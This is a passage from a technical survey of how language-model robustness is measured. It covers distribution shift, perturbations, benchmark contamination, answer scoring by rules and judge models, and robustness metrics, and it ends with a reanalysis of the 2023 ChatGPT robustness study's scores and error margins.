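| IMDb | Film reviews | 36.7 | 92.7 | No |
| SST | Single sentences from film reviews | 33.7 | 75.2 | Yes |
| SemEval | Tweets | 24.7 | 49.9 | Yes |

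The model did better on IMDb than on Amazon, perhaps because IMDb has no neutral reviews. Testing only on IMDb would have made the shift from products to films look harmless, but the same model lost almost 16 points on SST.

DynaSent shows a weakness in the rule that favours hard datasets. Its content is very close to Yelp's, with a similarity of 89.0, yet the model scored 42 points lower on it. Since DynaSent includes sentences that people wrote to fool a model, its low score probably comes more from adversarial writing than from an unfamiliar source. BOSS therefore measures both adversarial robustness and robustness to distribution shift, and an average over its datasets cannot separate the two.

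### What is outside secret training data?

Yuan, Chen and colleagues knew what data T5-large had learned the task from because they had trained it themselves. The training data for most commercial models is secret, as GLUE-X notes about ChatGPT, so outsiders cannot tell what it excludes. Some evaluators assume that their test data is out-of-distribution for the models they test, as *On Adversarial Robustness and Out-of-Distribution Robustness of Large Language Models* (2024) explicitly does for its two shifted datasets.

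Ailem, Marazopoulou and colleagues (2024) write in *Examining the robustness of LLM evaluation to the distributional assumptions of benchmarks* that the full range of prompts a benchmark is supposed to represent is usually not well defined for language models. For example, two companies may both use a model for natural language inference but send it completely different text.

ChatGPT's training data is secret but reportedly ran to 2021, so Wang and colleagues tried to avoid testing it on data it had already seen by using two datasets released in 2022: the Flipkart product reviews and DDXPlus, a set of medical cases in which the model picks a diagnosis from 50 options. They called these "out-of-example" datasets because ChatGPT could not have trained on the published files. They also argued that data can shift over time, so newer reviews may differ from older ones even on the same subject.

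They then conceded that the two datasets might not be out-of-distribution for ChatGPT, because product reviews and medical diagnosis are common subjects on the internet and it had probably seen a great deal of similar text. They called for new datasets from rarer subjects.

The argument from dates has two further limits. First, the text in a dataset may be older than the dataset's release, and reviews in a 2022 file may have been online for years. Second, the argument does not hold for newer models. Flipkart and DDXPlus have now been public for about four years, so the developer of a current model could easily have trained on both.

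It is safer to make no claim about the training data and simply describe the difference between a model's scores on, for example, film reviews and tweets as a shift between those two kinds of text. Another option is to restyle sentences whose labels are known. *aiXamine* (2025) uses a test set of 9,592 sentences made this way, in which one of the changes replaces "do" with "doth". Restyling should not change a sentence's label, so a lower score on the restyled sentences can be attributed to the style. However, old-fashioned English is hard to call unfamiliar to the model, because the training data probably included Shakespeare.

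### Small changes to existing questions

Perturbation is the cheapest method, because a program can apply it to any set of questions. Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, sort perturbations into four types. Applied to the question "Which gas do plants take in from the air?", they could look like this:

| Type | What the program does | Possible result |
|---|---|---|
| Word-level noise | Adds typos or spaces; drops, joins or splits words | Whcih gas do plnats take in from the air? |
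| Padding | Puts quotation marks, spaces or line breaks at both ends | """""Which gas do plants take in from the air?""""" |
| Added context | Adds a persona, an emotional phrase or an explanation | You are a botanist. Which gas do plants take in from the air? |
| Paraphrase | Changes the wording or the grammar | What gas do plants absorb from the atmosphere? |

The tester also has to decide how strong the noise should be. By default, Brittlebench gives each word a 50% chance of a typo. *LANTERN* (Kodavali and Singh, 2026) uses three levels, altering 10%, 30% or 50% of the words in a question. Few people misspell half their words, so a test at the highest level measures a model's limits more than its performance in ordinary use.

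Random noise can also turn one real word into another. Kodavali and Singh have a question about which fallacy "happens when someone" draws a certain conclusion, and the program changed that phrase to "happens which slmeone". Most readers can still work out the question, but the same kind of accident could turn "now" into "not" and change the meaning.

Kodavali and Singh also change the answer options. In one version, they replace a wrong option with "None of these". In another, they replace the correct option, so "None of these" becomes the correct answer. The model then has to reject every other option instead of recognising the right one. This is a different and possibly harder task, so a lower score does not necessarily mean that the model is sensitive to wording.

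### Checking that the answer is still the same

Romanou and colleagues count a perturbation as valid if the expected answer stays the same and the question still contains everything needed to reach it. They checked the four riskiest kinds of word-level noise: typos, deleted function words, joined words and split words. Three experts labelled 35 examples of each kind from each of six benchmarks. GPT-5 then judged 100 examples of each kind from each benchmark. It found that five of these 2,400 examples had lost crucial information, which is the basis for the paper's figure of 99.8% valid examples.

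The five failures followed a pattern in which the edits could change or obscure a question's meaning. Splitting "greater than" can change the question's logic, and deleting "of" or "to" can make the relation between two quantities unclear.

The 99.8% figure comes from GPT-5, however, and is probably too high. GPT-5 and the experts gave the same label 94% of the time. Since GPT-5 rejected only 0.2% of the examples, the experts probably rejected far more. A language model may also be a poor judge of whether people can still read a garbled sentence. Even so, an error rate of a few percent would be much lower than that of AdvGLUE's raw examples, because the noise is random rather than chosen to change a model's answer.

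The check covered only multiple-choice questions. In programming tasks, splitting words can damage the code in the prompt. Romanou and colleagues found that models copied the damage into their own programs, writing "numbe r" for "number", so the programs failed to run. These programs counted as wrong answers, although the reasoning was often sound.

Paraphrases have the opposite problem, because they may make a question easier. Romanou and colleagues generated theirs with GPT-4o, and about 98% of human quality ratings were four or five out of five. Most of the open-weight models lost little accuracy on these paraphrases, and some gained. The models may handle rewording well, or the paraphrases may be easier than the original questions. Romanou and colleagues point out that a language model tends to standardise what it rewrites. This may smooth out awkward questions, and text written by a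 model may be easier for other models to process.

A tester can reduce this problem by asking people to write the paraphrases. Romanou and colleagues cite earlier work by Sun, Shaib and Wallace in which instructions reworded by people consistently lowered performance. The two results aren't directly comparable, because one is about instructions and the other is about questions, but they are reason enough not to rely only on paraphrases written by a model.

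### Questions the model has already seen

Even in a zero-shot test, the developer may have trained the model on the test questions, by accident or on purpose. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) lists several ways this happens. Developers collect web pages that include the benchmark's files, or blog posts and teaching materials that discuss its questions. They may also fine-tune on question-and-answer collections that contain similar items, and some deliberately add test questions to raise their scores.

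Contamination can have a large effect on scores. In *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025), researchers fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on data that included three full copies of each of six benchmarks. The model averaged 53.3% on those benchmarks, compared with 42.5% when it was trained on a similar amount of clean data instead.

Developers try to remove test questions from training data by searching for matching text, but this misses reworded questions. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, measured how many such questions get through. They searched the public training data of Olmo 3, including all of its fine-tuning data and a 1% sample of its earlier training data. For each test problem, they found the training items closest in meaning and had another language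 model judge whether solving each item would be enough to solve the test problem.

They found at least one such duplicate for every problem in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, and for 76% of the problems in CodeForces, a set of competition programming problems. No single standard filter removed more than 6.5% of the duplicates. They also found exact copies of at least 49.5% of the test questions in ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles. The Olmo team has since dealt with these copies.

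To measure the effect on scores, Spiesberger and colleagues fine-tuned Olmo 3 on reworded versions of half the questions in MuSR, a reasoning benchmark. Accuracy rose by about 20 points on both halves, although the model had not seen the second half in any form. When they mixed in duplicates at the rate they had estimated for real training data, accuracy on the unseen half still rose by 10–11 points. They found no duplicates of MuSR questions in the Olmo data they searched, so the experiment shows how much this kind of leak can raise scores, not how much published MuSR scores are inflated. The effect also varied between benchmarks.

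Leaks distort robustness results in either direction. Suppose a model can solve 60 of 100 questions and has memorised the answers to another 20, so it scores 80. If it recognises only half of the memorised questions once they contain typos, its score drops to 70, even though the typos did not affect its ability to solve anything. If the altered questions have leaked too, the model will look more robust than it is. Wang and colleagues took precautions against leaks only in their test of distribution shift. Their adversarial test used ANLI, from 2019, and the public part of AdvGLUE, from 2021.

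Altered questions can help reveal a leak. *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) proposes deleting information from questions, rewriting them and adding noise, then looking for nonsensical results, such as a score that rises when the questions get worse. Such gains were widespread but much larger for some models than others, so the same score may be less trustworthy for one model than for another.

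Writing new questions is a more direct way to deal with leaks. *EsoLang-Bench* (2026) cites a comparison between GSM8K, a widely used set of school mathematics problems, and GSM1k, a newer set of the same kind. Some models did up to 8% worse on the new problems. This gap probably understates how much seeing the old problems helped, because models may also benefit from the leak on new questions in a familiar format. In the MuSR experiment, training on half of a benchmark helped just as much with the unseen half.

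New questions also have to stay secret. AdvGLUE's makers kept 90% of their items hidden and asked developers to upload their models for testing. Outsiders could not upload ChatGPT, so Wang and colleagues had to use the public items. Anyone testing a closed model on private questions has to send them to the company that runs it and trust the company not to train on them.

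## How answers are scored and robustness is calculated

A language model replies in free text, so a tester has to mark each reply right or wrong before calculating anything. Marking some replies incorrectly can make a consistent model look inconsistent.

### Reading an answer

The oldest method ignores the reply. Before writing each token, a model gives every possible token a probability. After a multiple-choice question, the tester can look up the probabilities of the options and count the most probable one as the model's answer. For an option $o$ with several tokens $o_1, o_2, \dots$, the score is the log-likelihood:

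$$s(o)=\sum_{t}\log P(o_t\mid \text{prompt},\,o_1,\dots,o_{t-1})$$

According to *Look at the Text* (2024), researchers ranked answer options by probability because older models such as GPT-3 followed instructions so poorly that their text was hard to interpret. Chat models may begin with "Sure" or a refusal, so their first-token probabilities are a poor guide to the option they go on to choose. *My Answer is C* (2024) reports that these probabilities "heavily" misrepresent the text such models write, and are more sensitive than that text to the format of the prompt. A tester who uses them will therefore tend to find more sensitivity than a user would notice.

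The usual alternative is an extraction rule, which searches the reply for a pattern such as "the answer is" followed by a letter. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) describes a two-stage version. A program tries five patterns in order, and then GPT-4o-mini, a small language model, reads the question and the reply and picks out the letter. The program's result is used only if GPT-4o-mini returns nothing.

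Simpler rules can misread answers. The standard code for MMLU-Pro, whose questions have up to ten options, accepts any standalone letter from A to J if its main patterns fail, so it can mistake the English words "A" and "I" for answers. *ABCD* (2026), which adapts this code, reports that the main rule worked on over 95% of replies from most models but only 70–80% of replies from two DeepSeek models, mostly because of formatting problems such as missing spaces. *Mind the Gap... or Not?* (2025) examines a rule for mathematics answers in several languages that treats every full stop as a decimal point and drops the zeros after it. This rule would read the German "1.000", which means one thousand, as 1.

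A tester can also ask another language model, called a judge, whether the reply is correct, given the question and the correct answer. A judge can recognise "fifty years" and "50 years" as the same answer, but it costs more to run than a rule.

### Correct answers that count as wrong

In *BERT-as-a-Judge*, Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues (2026) measured how much rule-based scoring can understate a model's accuracy. They tested 36 open-weight models zero-shot on 15 tasks and asked them to end each reply with "Final answer:" followed by the answer. They then compared the rule-based scores with those of a large judge model, which agreed with human scores 97.5% of the time on a sample of 3,212.

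The rule could mark a correct reply wrong if it found no answer in the required format, or if the answer it found did not match the reference text closely enough.

| Model | Task | Accuracy hidden by the rule (points) | No readable answer | Failed match | Average change in rank among 36 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 70B | Mathematics | 30.4 | 29.0 | 1.4 | Down 13.3 |
| Qwen-3 32B | Multiple choice | 23.8 | 0.5 | 23.3 | Down 17.6 |
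| Gemma-3 27B | Finding answers in a passage | 28.7 | 0.0 | 28.7 | Down 2.1 |

Llama-3 70B broke the format in over 60% of its mathematics replies. Gemma-3 27B followed the format almost perfectly on the passage tasks but still lost nearly 29 points, which Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues often attribute to wordy answers. The rule scored Gemma-3 4B almost correctly on multiple choice, but the model rose about six places there because the rule lowered its competitors' scores more.

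If a scoring rule lowered accuracy by the same 30 points on every version of a question, the measured accuracy would be too low, but the drop between versions would be correct. The measured drop can be wrong when a changed prompt also changes how the model formats its reply. Romanou and colleagues counted only answers inside a specified tag. With worked examples in the prompt and quotation marks around the question, Llama 3.1 8B scored 10.7% on six multiple-choice benchmarks, far below what guessing would give. Many of its replies probably contained no answer that the scoring program could read.

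Whether the test should count a format error as a failure depends on who uses the reply. A person would still find the answer, but software that looks for the same tag as the test would get nothing.

Replacing the rule with a judge helps only if the judge is accurate. On MMLU, the rule gave the same mark as the large judge 88.1% of the time. When Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues used Qwen-3 models as judges, the 14B model agreed with the large judge 98.6% of the time, but the 0.6B model agreed only 50.2%, about as often as a coin toss would. Their own judge, which has just 210 million parameters, reached 98.5%, but it had the advantage of being trained on about a million of the large judge's marks.

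### "Flaw or Artifact?"

Some of the sensitivity that researchers have attributed to models may come from scoring rules that misread replies. Hua, Tang and colleagues tested this in *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025) by putting the questions of six benchmarks into 12 differently worded templates and running seven models on them, four with open weights and three closed. The multiple-choice templates also differed in format. Some labelled the options with letters and others with numbers, and one required the reply "I have chosen option" followed by the letter.

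The results were scored first with older methods and then by a judge model, Gemini 2.0 Flash. For multiple choice, the older method compares option probabilities, and it was used only for the four open models. For NarrativeQA, a set of questions about stories, the older method measures word overlap with the reference answer. For the mathematics benchmark MATH, a program extracts the answer and checks whether it is mathematically equivalent to the correct one. The sixth benchmark, SimpleQA, has no rule-based scoring, so only the judge was used.

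On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, the accuracy of Google's Gemma-2 ranged from 25% to 90% across the templates under the older scoring, with a standard deviation of 28 percentage points. When the judge scored the answers, the standard deviation fell to half a point. It also fell for an older model, Llama-2 7B, from 14.1 points to 1.8, so the improvement did not come from newer models varying less across templates.

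Hua and colleagues also checked whether the templates ranked the models in the same order. They used Spearman's rank correlation. If model $k$ moves by $g_k$ places from one template to another, the correlation for $K$ models is

$$\rho = 1-\frac{6\,(g_1^2+g_2^2+\dots+g_K^2)}{K^3-K}$$

Two identical model rankings score 1. With four models, swapping two neighbours in one ranking lowers the score to 0.8. The table shows the average score over all pairs of templates, and both columns use the same models.

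| Benchmark | Older scoring | Judge |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.30 | 0.92 |
| OpenbookQA | 0.42 | 0.74 |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.15 | 0.50 |
| NarrativeQA | 0.59 | 0.87 |
| MATH | 0.96 | 0.96 |

The MATH result suggests that a well-made rule can do as well as a judge. The multiple-choice results don't show whether this is true, because the models also went from writing nothing under the older scoring to writing out an answer under the judge. A good extraction rule applied to the same written answers might have removed most of the variation too.

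On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the ranking of the four open models still depended a good deal on the template, even with the judge. The correlation rises to 0.90 when all seven models are ranked, but part of that rise may be only because large differences between models are easier to rank than small ones.

Hua and colleagues then had three students mark by hand one model's replies to 50 questions from each benchmark under all 12 templates. The students' marks mostly agreed with the judge's, though less so on NarrativeQA. On 73% of the questions, the reply was right under every template or wrong under every template, which Hua and colleagues present as evidence that templates have little effect. But on the other 27%, and on 48% of the GPQA Diamond questions, whether the reply was right depended on the template. The models always chose their most probable token,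 so randomness should account for little of this.

Much of the reported swing in accuracy and rankings across templates was an artifact of scoring. Individual answers can still change while the average stays level, if a model gains roughly as many correct answers as it loses when the template changes. That balance doesn't help a user who asks one question in one wording.

### Is the judge sensitive too?

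A judge is also a language model, so its verdict may depend on how the tester words the request. Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026), in *JudgeSense*, took up this question in reply to Hua and colleagues. They tested 25 judges on 880 items. Each judge saw an item under two wordings, such as "Is this statement factually correct?" and "Is the following statement accurate?", and saw each wording twice. The cost of rewording is

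$$\Delta\text{JSS}=\text{JSS}_{\text{para}}-\text{JSS}_{\text{rep}}$$

Here $\text{JSS}_{\text{para}}$ is the share of items on which the judge gives the same verdict under both wordings, and $\text{JSS}_{\text{rep}}$ is the share on which it gives the same verdict when the tester repeats one wording. The subtraction keeps the judge's ordinary randomness from counting as sensitivity to wording.

The average was −0.057 for factual statements, meaning that rewording changed about six more verdicts in a hundred than plain repetition did. It was −0.181 when the judges rated the coherence of summaries from one to five. Much of that came from the five-point scale, since the average shrank to −0.074 when Bellibatlu and colleagues merged the ratings into high and low. The effect was smaller when the judges chose the better of two passages or two responses, and the researchers could not establish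 that it exceeded 0.02, the smallest effect they considered meaningful in practice.

These figures do not refute Hua and colleagues' result. The judges in *JudgeSense* had no correct answer to consult, which makes their job harder than checking a reply against a reference. Hua and colleagues also gave the judge the same instructions for all 12 templates of a benchmark, so the wording of those instructions could not have caused differences between templates, though it could cause differences between studies that instruct their judges differently.

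The judge's verdict is also text, so a program has to parse it. When Bellibatlu and colleagues asked a Claude Sonnet model to choose the more relevant of two passages, their program could not parse 22% of the model's outputs.

### Four questions in four versions

Once every reply has a mark, the results fit in a grid. Suppose a tester gives a model four questions in four versions each, and marks a right answer 1 and a wrong one 0:

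| | Original | Paraphrase | Typos | Padding | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| Question 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| Question 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| Question 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| **Accuracy** | **75%** | **75%** | **50%** | **50%** | **62.5%** |

Let $Y_{ij}$ be the mark for question $i$ in version $j$, with $n$ questions, $m$ versions and the original as version 1. The accuracy on one version and the mean accuracy over all versions are

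$$A_j=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}Y_{ij},\qquad \bar A=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}A_j$$

The model gives 10 right answers out of 16, so its mean accuracy is 62.5%. Without the original, the mean would be 58.3%, so testers need to state which versions they averaged.

The drop compares an altered version with the original:

$$\text{absolute drop}=A_1-A_j,\qquad \text{relative drop}=\frac{A_1-A_j}{A_1}$$

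With typos, accuracy falls from 75% to 50%, an absolute drop of 25 points and a relative drop of 33%. Romanou and colleagues report the drop to the lowest-scoring version in each group of perturbations, which is always at least as large as the average drop. A paper's formula is also worth checking. In *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance*, Ashury-Tahan, Gera and colleagues (2026) print the relative drop with the original score divided by the altered one, apparently by mistake. That formula would give −50% in this example instead of 33%.

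Neither kind of drop completely fairly compares models that start from different accuracies. A ten-point fall is a relative drop of 11% for a model that starts at 90%, but 25% for one that starts at 40%. Effective robustness, a measure based on the accuracy expected after a shift, addresses this problem. Guessing also makes drops harder to interpret. If the four questions have four options each, guessing scores 25% on average, so the fall from 75% to 50% halves the model's lead over guessing, although the relative drop is only a third.

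### The worst case

There are two ways to calculate worst-case accuracy. One takes the version with the lowest accuracy, and the other takes the worst result on each question separately:

$$A_{\text{worst version}}=\min_j A_j,\qquad A_{\text{worst per question}}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\min_j Y_{ij}$$

Both are 50% in the example, but they can differ. Suppose the model also answered question 4 correctly with typos and with padding. Every version would then score 75%, so there would be no drop and the standard deviation across versions would be zero. But the model would still get questions 3 and 4 wrong in two versions each, so the worst-per-question accuracy would still be 50%. Stable averages like those in *Flaw or Artifact?* can hide this pattern.

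The per-question figure more closely reflects accuracy against an attacker who can choose a different edit for every input. Like any result from a fixed set of inputs, it is only an upper bound on accuracy under attack. Romanou and colleagues cite an argument by Cao and colleagues that worst-case performance is a lower bound on a model's capability. Both can be true because capability here means what the model can do when the question is well worded.

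Using more versions of a question also lowers the worst-case score by chance alone. If a model answers a question correctly 95% of the time whatever the wording, it has an 81% chance of getting all 4 versions right, but a 36% chance of getting all 20 right. So worst-case scores are comparable only between tests with the same number of versions per question.

### Attack success rate

The attack success rate covers only the questions that the model answered correctly before the attack:

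$$\text{ASR}_j=\frac{\sum_i Y_{i1}\,(1-Y_{ij})}{\sum_i Y_{i1}}$$

Without typos, the model in the example gets questions 1, 2 and 3 right. Typos make it fail question 3, so the attack success rate is 1 in 3. The error rate on the version with typos is 2 in 4, because it includes question 4, which the model also got wrong without typos.

The attack success rate equals the relative drop here only because no wrong answer became right. If typos had corrected the answer to question 4 while making the answer to question 3 wrong, accuracy would have stayed at 75% and the relative drop would have been zero, but the attack success rate would still have been 1 in 3.

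Some papers use "attack success rate" to mean the plain error rate. The attack success rate that Wang and colleagues report for ANLI must be the error rate, because people wrote ANLI's statements from scratch and there are no unattacked originals to compare them with.

### Consistency

Ashury-Tahan and colleagues call a model robust on a question only if it gives the same answer in every version. If $a_{ij}$ is the model's answer to question $i$ in version $j$, then

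$$\text{output consistency}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\left[a_{i1}=a_{i2}=\dots=a_{im}\right]$$

where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Replacing the answers $a_{ij}$ with the marks $Y_{ij}$ gives the consistency of correctness. In the example this is 75%, because only question 3 has mixed marks.

Output consistency could be lower. Question 4 was marked wrong four times, but the model may have given several different wrong answers, which would make its output consistency 50%. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues make the same distinction and treat only consistent success as clear evidence of stability. Consistent success is also 50% in the example, and it always equals the worst-per-question accuracy.

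An accurate model will often be consistent because it is usually right. To allow for this, Ashury-Tahan and colleagues calculate how consistent a model with accuracy $p$ would be if its answers to the different versions of a question were independent. The chance of getting all $m$ versions right is then $p^m$. With their 24 versions, a model with 97% accuracy would get all of them right on 48% of questions, and a model with 80% accuracy on about 0.5%. A consistency score of 60% would be slightly above the expected rate for the first model and far above it for the second.

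### Splitting the variance

Romanou and colleagues wanted to separate two reasons why marks differ, namely that some questions are harder than others and that some wordings of the same question fail. They divide the variance of all the marks into two parts:

$$\underbrace{\operatorname{Var}(Y)}_{\text{total}}=\underbrace{\operatorname{Var}_i(\bar Y_i)}_{\text{difficulty}}+\underbrace{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bar Y_i(1-\bar Y_i)}_{\text{wording}}$$

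Here $\bar Y_i$ is the share of versions in which the model gets question $i$ right. For marks of 0 and 1, the total variance is $\bar A(1-\bar A)$, or $0.625\times0.375=0.234$ in the example. Questions 1, 2 and 4 contribute nothing to the wording part because their marks never change. Question 3 contributes $0.5\times0.5=0.25$, and dividing by four questions gives 0.0625. The wording share is therefore $0.0625/0.234$, or 27%, and differences in difficulty account for the other 73%.

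For a model tested on several benchmarks, Romanou and colleagues add up the variance due to wording on each benchmark and divide by the sum of the total variances. Benchmarks on which the model scores near 50% count most because their total variance is largest.

The word "wording" promises slightly too much. A model may give different answers to an identical prompt, and the complete formula has a separate term for this:

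$$\operatorname{Var}(Y)=\operatorname{Var}_D\big(\mathbb{E}_{P,R}[Y\mid D]\big)+\mathbb{E}_D\big[\operatorname{Var}_P(\mathbb{E}_R[Y\mid D,P])\big]+\mathbb{E}_{D,P}\big[\operatorname{Var}_R(Y\mid D,P)\big]$$

$D$ stands for the question, $P$ for the version and $R$ for the run. The three terms measure difficulty, wording and differences between runs. Romanou and colleagues ran each prompt once, so they could not separate the effect of wording from differences between runs, and they describe the share they attribute to wording as an upper bound. If the example model was guessing on question 3, it could easily have produced the same grid without being sensitive to wording.

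### A trap in the wording share

Suppose a model gets 99 of 100 questions right in every version and gets the last one right in half of its versions. Its mean accuracy is 99.5%. The total variance is $0.995\times0.005=0.004975$, and the part due to wording is $0.25/100=0.0025$. Wording therefore accounts for about 50% of the variance, although the model is almost always right.

A second model always gets 50 questions right, always gets 40 wrong, and gets 10 right half the time. It has ten times as many unstable questions as the first model, but its wording share is only $0.025/0.2475$, or about 10%. Comparing the two shares would wrongly suggest that the second model is more stable.

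The share misleads because a nearly perfect model has hardly any variance to divide. If a fraction $q$ of the questions are right half the time and all the others are always right, the wording share is

$$\frac{q/4}{(1-q/2)(q/2)}=\frac{1}{2-q}$$

The share stays close to one half however small $q$ becomes. Romanou and colleagues make a related point when they interpret a high share on some benchmarks as a sign that models have nearly mastered the material. The wording part itself does not have this problem: it is 0.0025 for the first model and 0.025 for the second, so reports should give it alongside any share.

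### Choosing a measure

Evaluators have no unified set of robustness metrics, as Kumar and Mishra note, and a single number would not serve every decision anyway.

Someone choosing a model for ordinary customers mainly needs to know how accurate it is on the messages those customers send. The plain mean treats every version as equally common, so a better estimate weights each version by how often it occurs. If 90% of messages are clean and 10% have typos like those in the test, the example model should get $0.9\times75\%+0.1\times50\%=72.5\%$ right. The drop in accuracy is a poor guide to this choice, since a model that falls from 90% to 80% is still far better than one that falls from 60% to 58%. When two models have similar accuracy, users generally prefer the less sensitive one, according to *POSIX* (2024), so a consistency score can help choose between them.

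Worst-per-question accuracy is more useful than any average for putting a limit on failures, for example when an opponent picks the wording. The operator of a fake-news filter also needs the plain error rate on hostile inputs, because a missed article does the same harm whether or not the filter would have caught the original version. The attack success rate is more helpful to a developer working on defences, because it leaves out articles the filter would have missed without an attack.

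Researchers who study stability itself need to measure consistency and the part of the variance caused by wording. They also need to measure accuracy, because a model that answers "A" to every question is perfectly consistent. They need to run each version of a prompt several times to distinguish the effects of wording from random variation.

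## The 2023 ChatGPT study and how much its numbers can show

In February 2023, a few months after ChatGPT's release, Wang and colleagues knew of no thorough test of its robustness, so they ran one. ChatGPT mostly did better than nine other models on adversarial and unfamiliar inputs, though its results were "far from perfection". Those models are now obsolete, but the paper gives the size of every test set along with the scores, so a reader can calculate how uncertain the scores are.

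### Nine small tests

Five of the nine tasks come from AdvGLUE. In SST-2, the model decides whether a sentence from a film review is positive or negative, and in QQP, whether two questions from Quora mean the same thing. In MNLI and RTE, it decides whether one sentence follows from another, and in QNLI, whether a sentence contains the answer to a question. The sixth task is the third and hardest round of ANLI. Flipkart's product reviews and DDXPlus's medical cases test distribution shift. In the ninth task, the model translates 30 AdvGLUE sentences into Chinese.

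The paper reports a total of 2,089 examples, but the dataset sizes it lists add up to 2,237. The difference is 148, and SST-2 and QNLI each have 148 examples, so the researchers probably left one of them out of the sum. They say the study was small because ChatGPT had no programming interface. One researcher, who lived in the United States, ran all the ChatGPT tests.

The paper lists one prompt for each dataset. The DDXPlus prompt asks the model to imagine being an intern doctor and to choose from 49 diagnoses or "cannot decide". It also requires a one-word answer, although many of the options, such as "acute pulmonary edema", are longer. Wang and colleagues processed some outputs by hand because they could not fully control what the models wrote, but they do not say how many or by what rule. ChatGPT tended to offer medical suggestions instead of a definite diagnosis, so someone may have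 had to decide which option a reply matched.

### The scores

The adversarial scores are what the paper calls attack success rates, so lower is better. For Flipkart and DDXPlus it reports F1, for which higher is better. F1 combines two shares for each label. Precision is the share of the model's uses of a label that are correct, and recall is the share of the items with that label that the model finds:

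$$F_1=\frac{2\times\text{precision}\times\text{recall}}{\text{precision}+\text{recall}}$$

| Task | Items | Guessing | ChatGPT | Best rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 148 | 50.0 | 39.9 | Flan-T5, 40.5 |
| QQP | 78 | 50.0 | 18.0 | text-davinci-002, 28.2 |
| MNLI | 121 | 66.7 | 32.2 | text-davinci-003, 44.6 |
| QNLI | 148 | 50.0 | 34.5 | text-davinci-003, 38.5 |
| RTE | 81 | 50.0 | 24.7 | text-davinci-003, 34.6 |
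| ANLI, round 3 | 1,200 | 66.7 | 55.3 | BART-L, 57.7 |
| Flipkart (F1) | 331 | 20.0 | 60.6 | DeBERTa-L, 60.6 |
| DDXPlus (F1) | 100 | 4.0 | 20.2 | text-davinci-003, 19.6 |

The two text-davinci models are earlier OpenAI models based on GPT-3. In translation, text-davinci-003 beat ChatGPT on all three measures of quality.

BART-L came second on ANLI with only 407 million parameters, and DeBERTa-L, with 435 million, tied with ChatGPT on Flipkart and came third on QQP. For the inference tasks, Wang and colleagues used versions of both models already fine-tuned on natural language inference, and they concluded that fine-tuning on related tasks still helps.

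On SST-2, however, DeBERTa-L got 99 of 148 sentences wrong, far more than guessing would. One reason may be that AdvGLUE's sentences were chosen because they fooled BERT and RoBERTa. Wang, Xu and colleagues acknowledged the concern that a model could top their leaderboard just by making different errors from those two. DeBERTa-L is a modified BERT, so it may share more of BERT's weak points than ChatGPT does. Part of ChatGPT's lead over DeBERTa-L could therefore come from the use of BERT and RoBERTa to select the sentences.

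### Plain errors under another name

The published figures do not match the formula in the paper's appendix, which covers only questions that the model first got right. ChatGPT's 39.9 on SST-2 is 59 errors out of all 148 items, and its 18.0 on QQP is 14 errors out of all 78 (17.95%, rounded up).

The same calculation works for the other models. Ten models on five AdvGLUE tasks give 50 figures, and 49 of them are within 0.06 points of the percentage given by a whole number of errors out of the full test set. The exception is the SST-2 figure of 47.6 for OPT-66B, an open model from Meta. Under the conditional formula, each model would have its own denominator, which would make 49 matches extremely unlikely. The ANLI figure of 55.3, which can only be a plain error rate, corresponds to 664 errors in 1,200.

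ChatGPT got about 40% of the altered film-review sentences wrong, but the paper does not show how many of those it would have got wrong without the alterations. *DecodingTrust* (2023) tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on AdvGLUE and also measured their accuracy on the corresponding unaltered GLUE data. Those results are enough to calculate the drop in accuracy, but not the conditional attack success rate.

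### Two models with the same scores

GPT-J-6B, with 6 billion parameters, and BLOOM, with 176 billion, have identical scores on seven of the eight classification tasks. On the eighth, DDXPlus, GPT-J-6B scored 2.4 and BLOOM scored 0.1. Two models that were actually performing the tasks would be very unlikely to make exactly the same number of errors on tasks this varied.

Both models may have given one constant answer on each task. A model of any size that calls every pair of questions "equivalent" gets exactly the non-equivalent pairs wrong. On ANLI, both models were wrong 66.5% of the time, close to the two-thirds expected from always choosing the same label when three labels are equally common. The F1 score of 28.0 on Flipkart could also come from a constant answer. If that score is an unweighted average over the three labels, a model that always answers "positive" scores 28.0 when about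 72% of the reviews are positive.

The scoring program could also have produced this pattern by assigning a default label to any reply it could not parse. A copying error in the table is possible but less likely, because Flan-T5's scores match those of these two models only on QQP, QNLI and RTE.

Wang and colleagues were surprised that most models did little better than guessing, and they interpreted this as a sign of adversarial vulnerability. But if GPT-J-6B and BLOOM were not responding to the questions at all, their scores don't measure the effect of the attacks, because they might have scored just as badly on the original sentences.

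### The margin around 14 errors in 78

A score on 78 questions depends partly on which 78 questions are in the test. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions as a random sample from a much larger set of similar ones and asks how far the sample's score is likely to be from the score on the whole set. For a share $\hat p$ measured on $n$ questions, the standard error is

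$$\text{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{\hat p\,(1-\hat p)}{n}}$$

The usual 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of $\hat p$. If a tester repeatedly drew new samples and calculated an interval from each, about 95% of the intervals should contain the true share.

For small tests, these intervals are too narrow. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated tests in which they knew the true accuracy. With 100 questions, the usual 95% intervals contained it only 92.5% of the time. The formula also fails completely when a model gets every question right, because it then gives a standard error of zero. Bowyer and colleagues recommend a Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval, which with $z=1.96$ is

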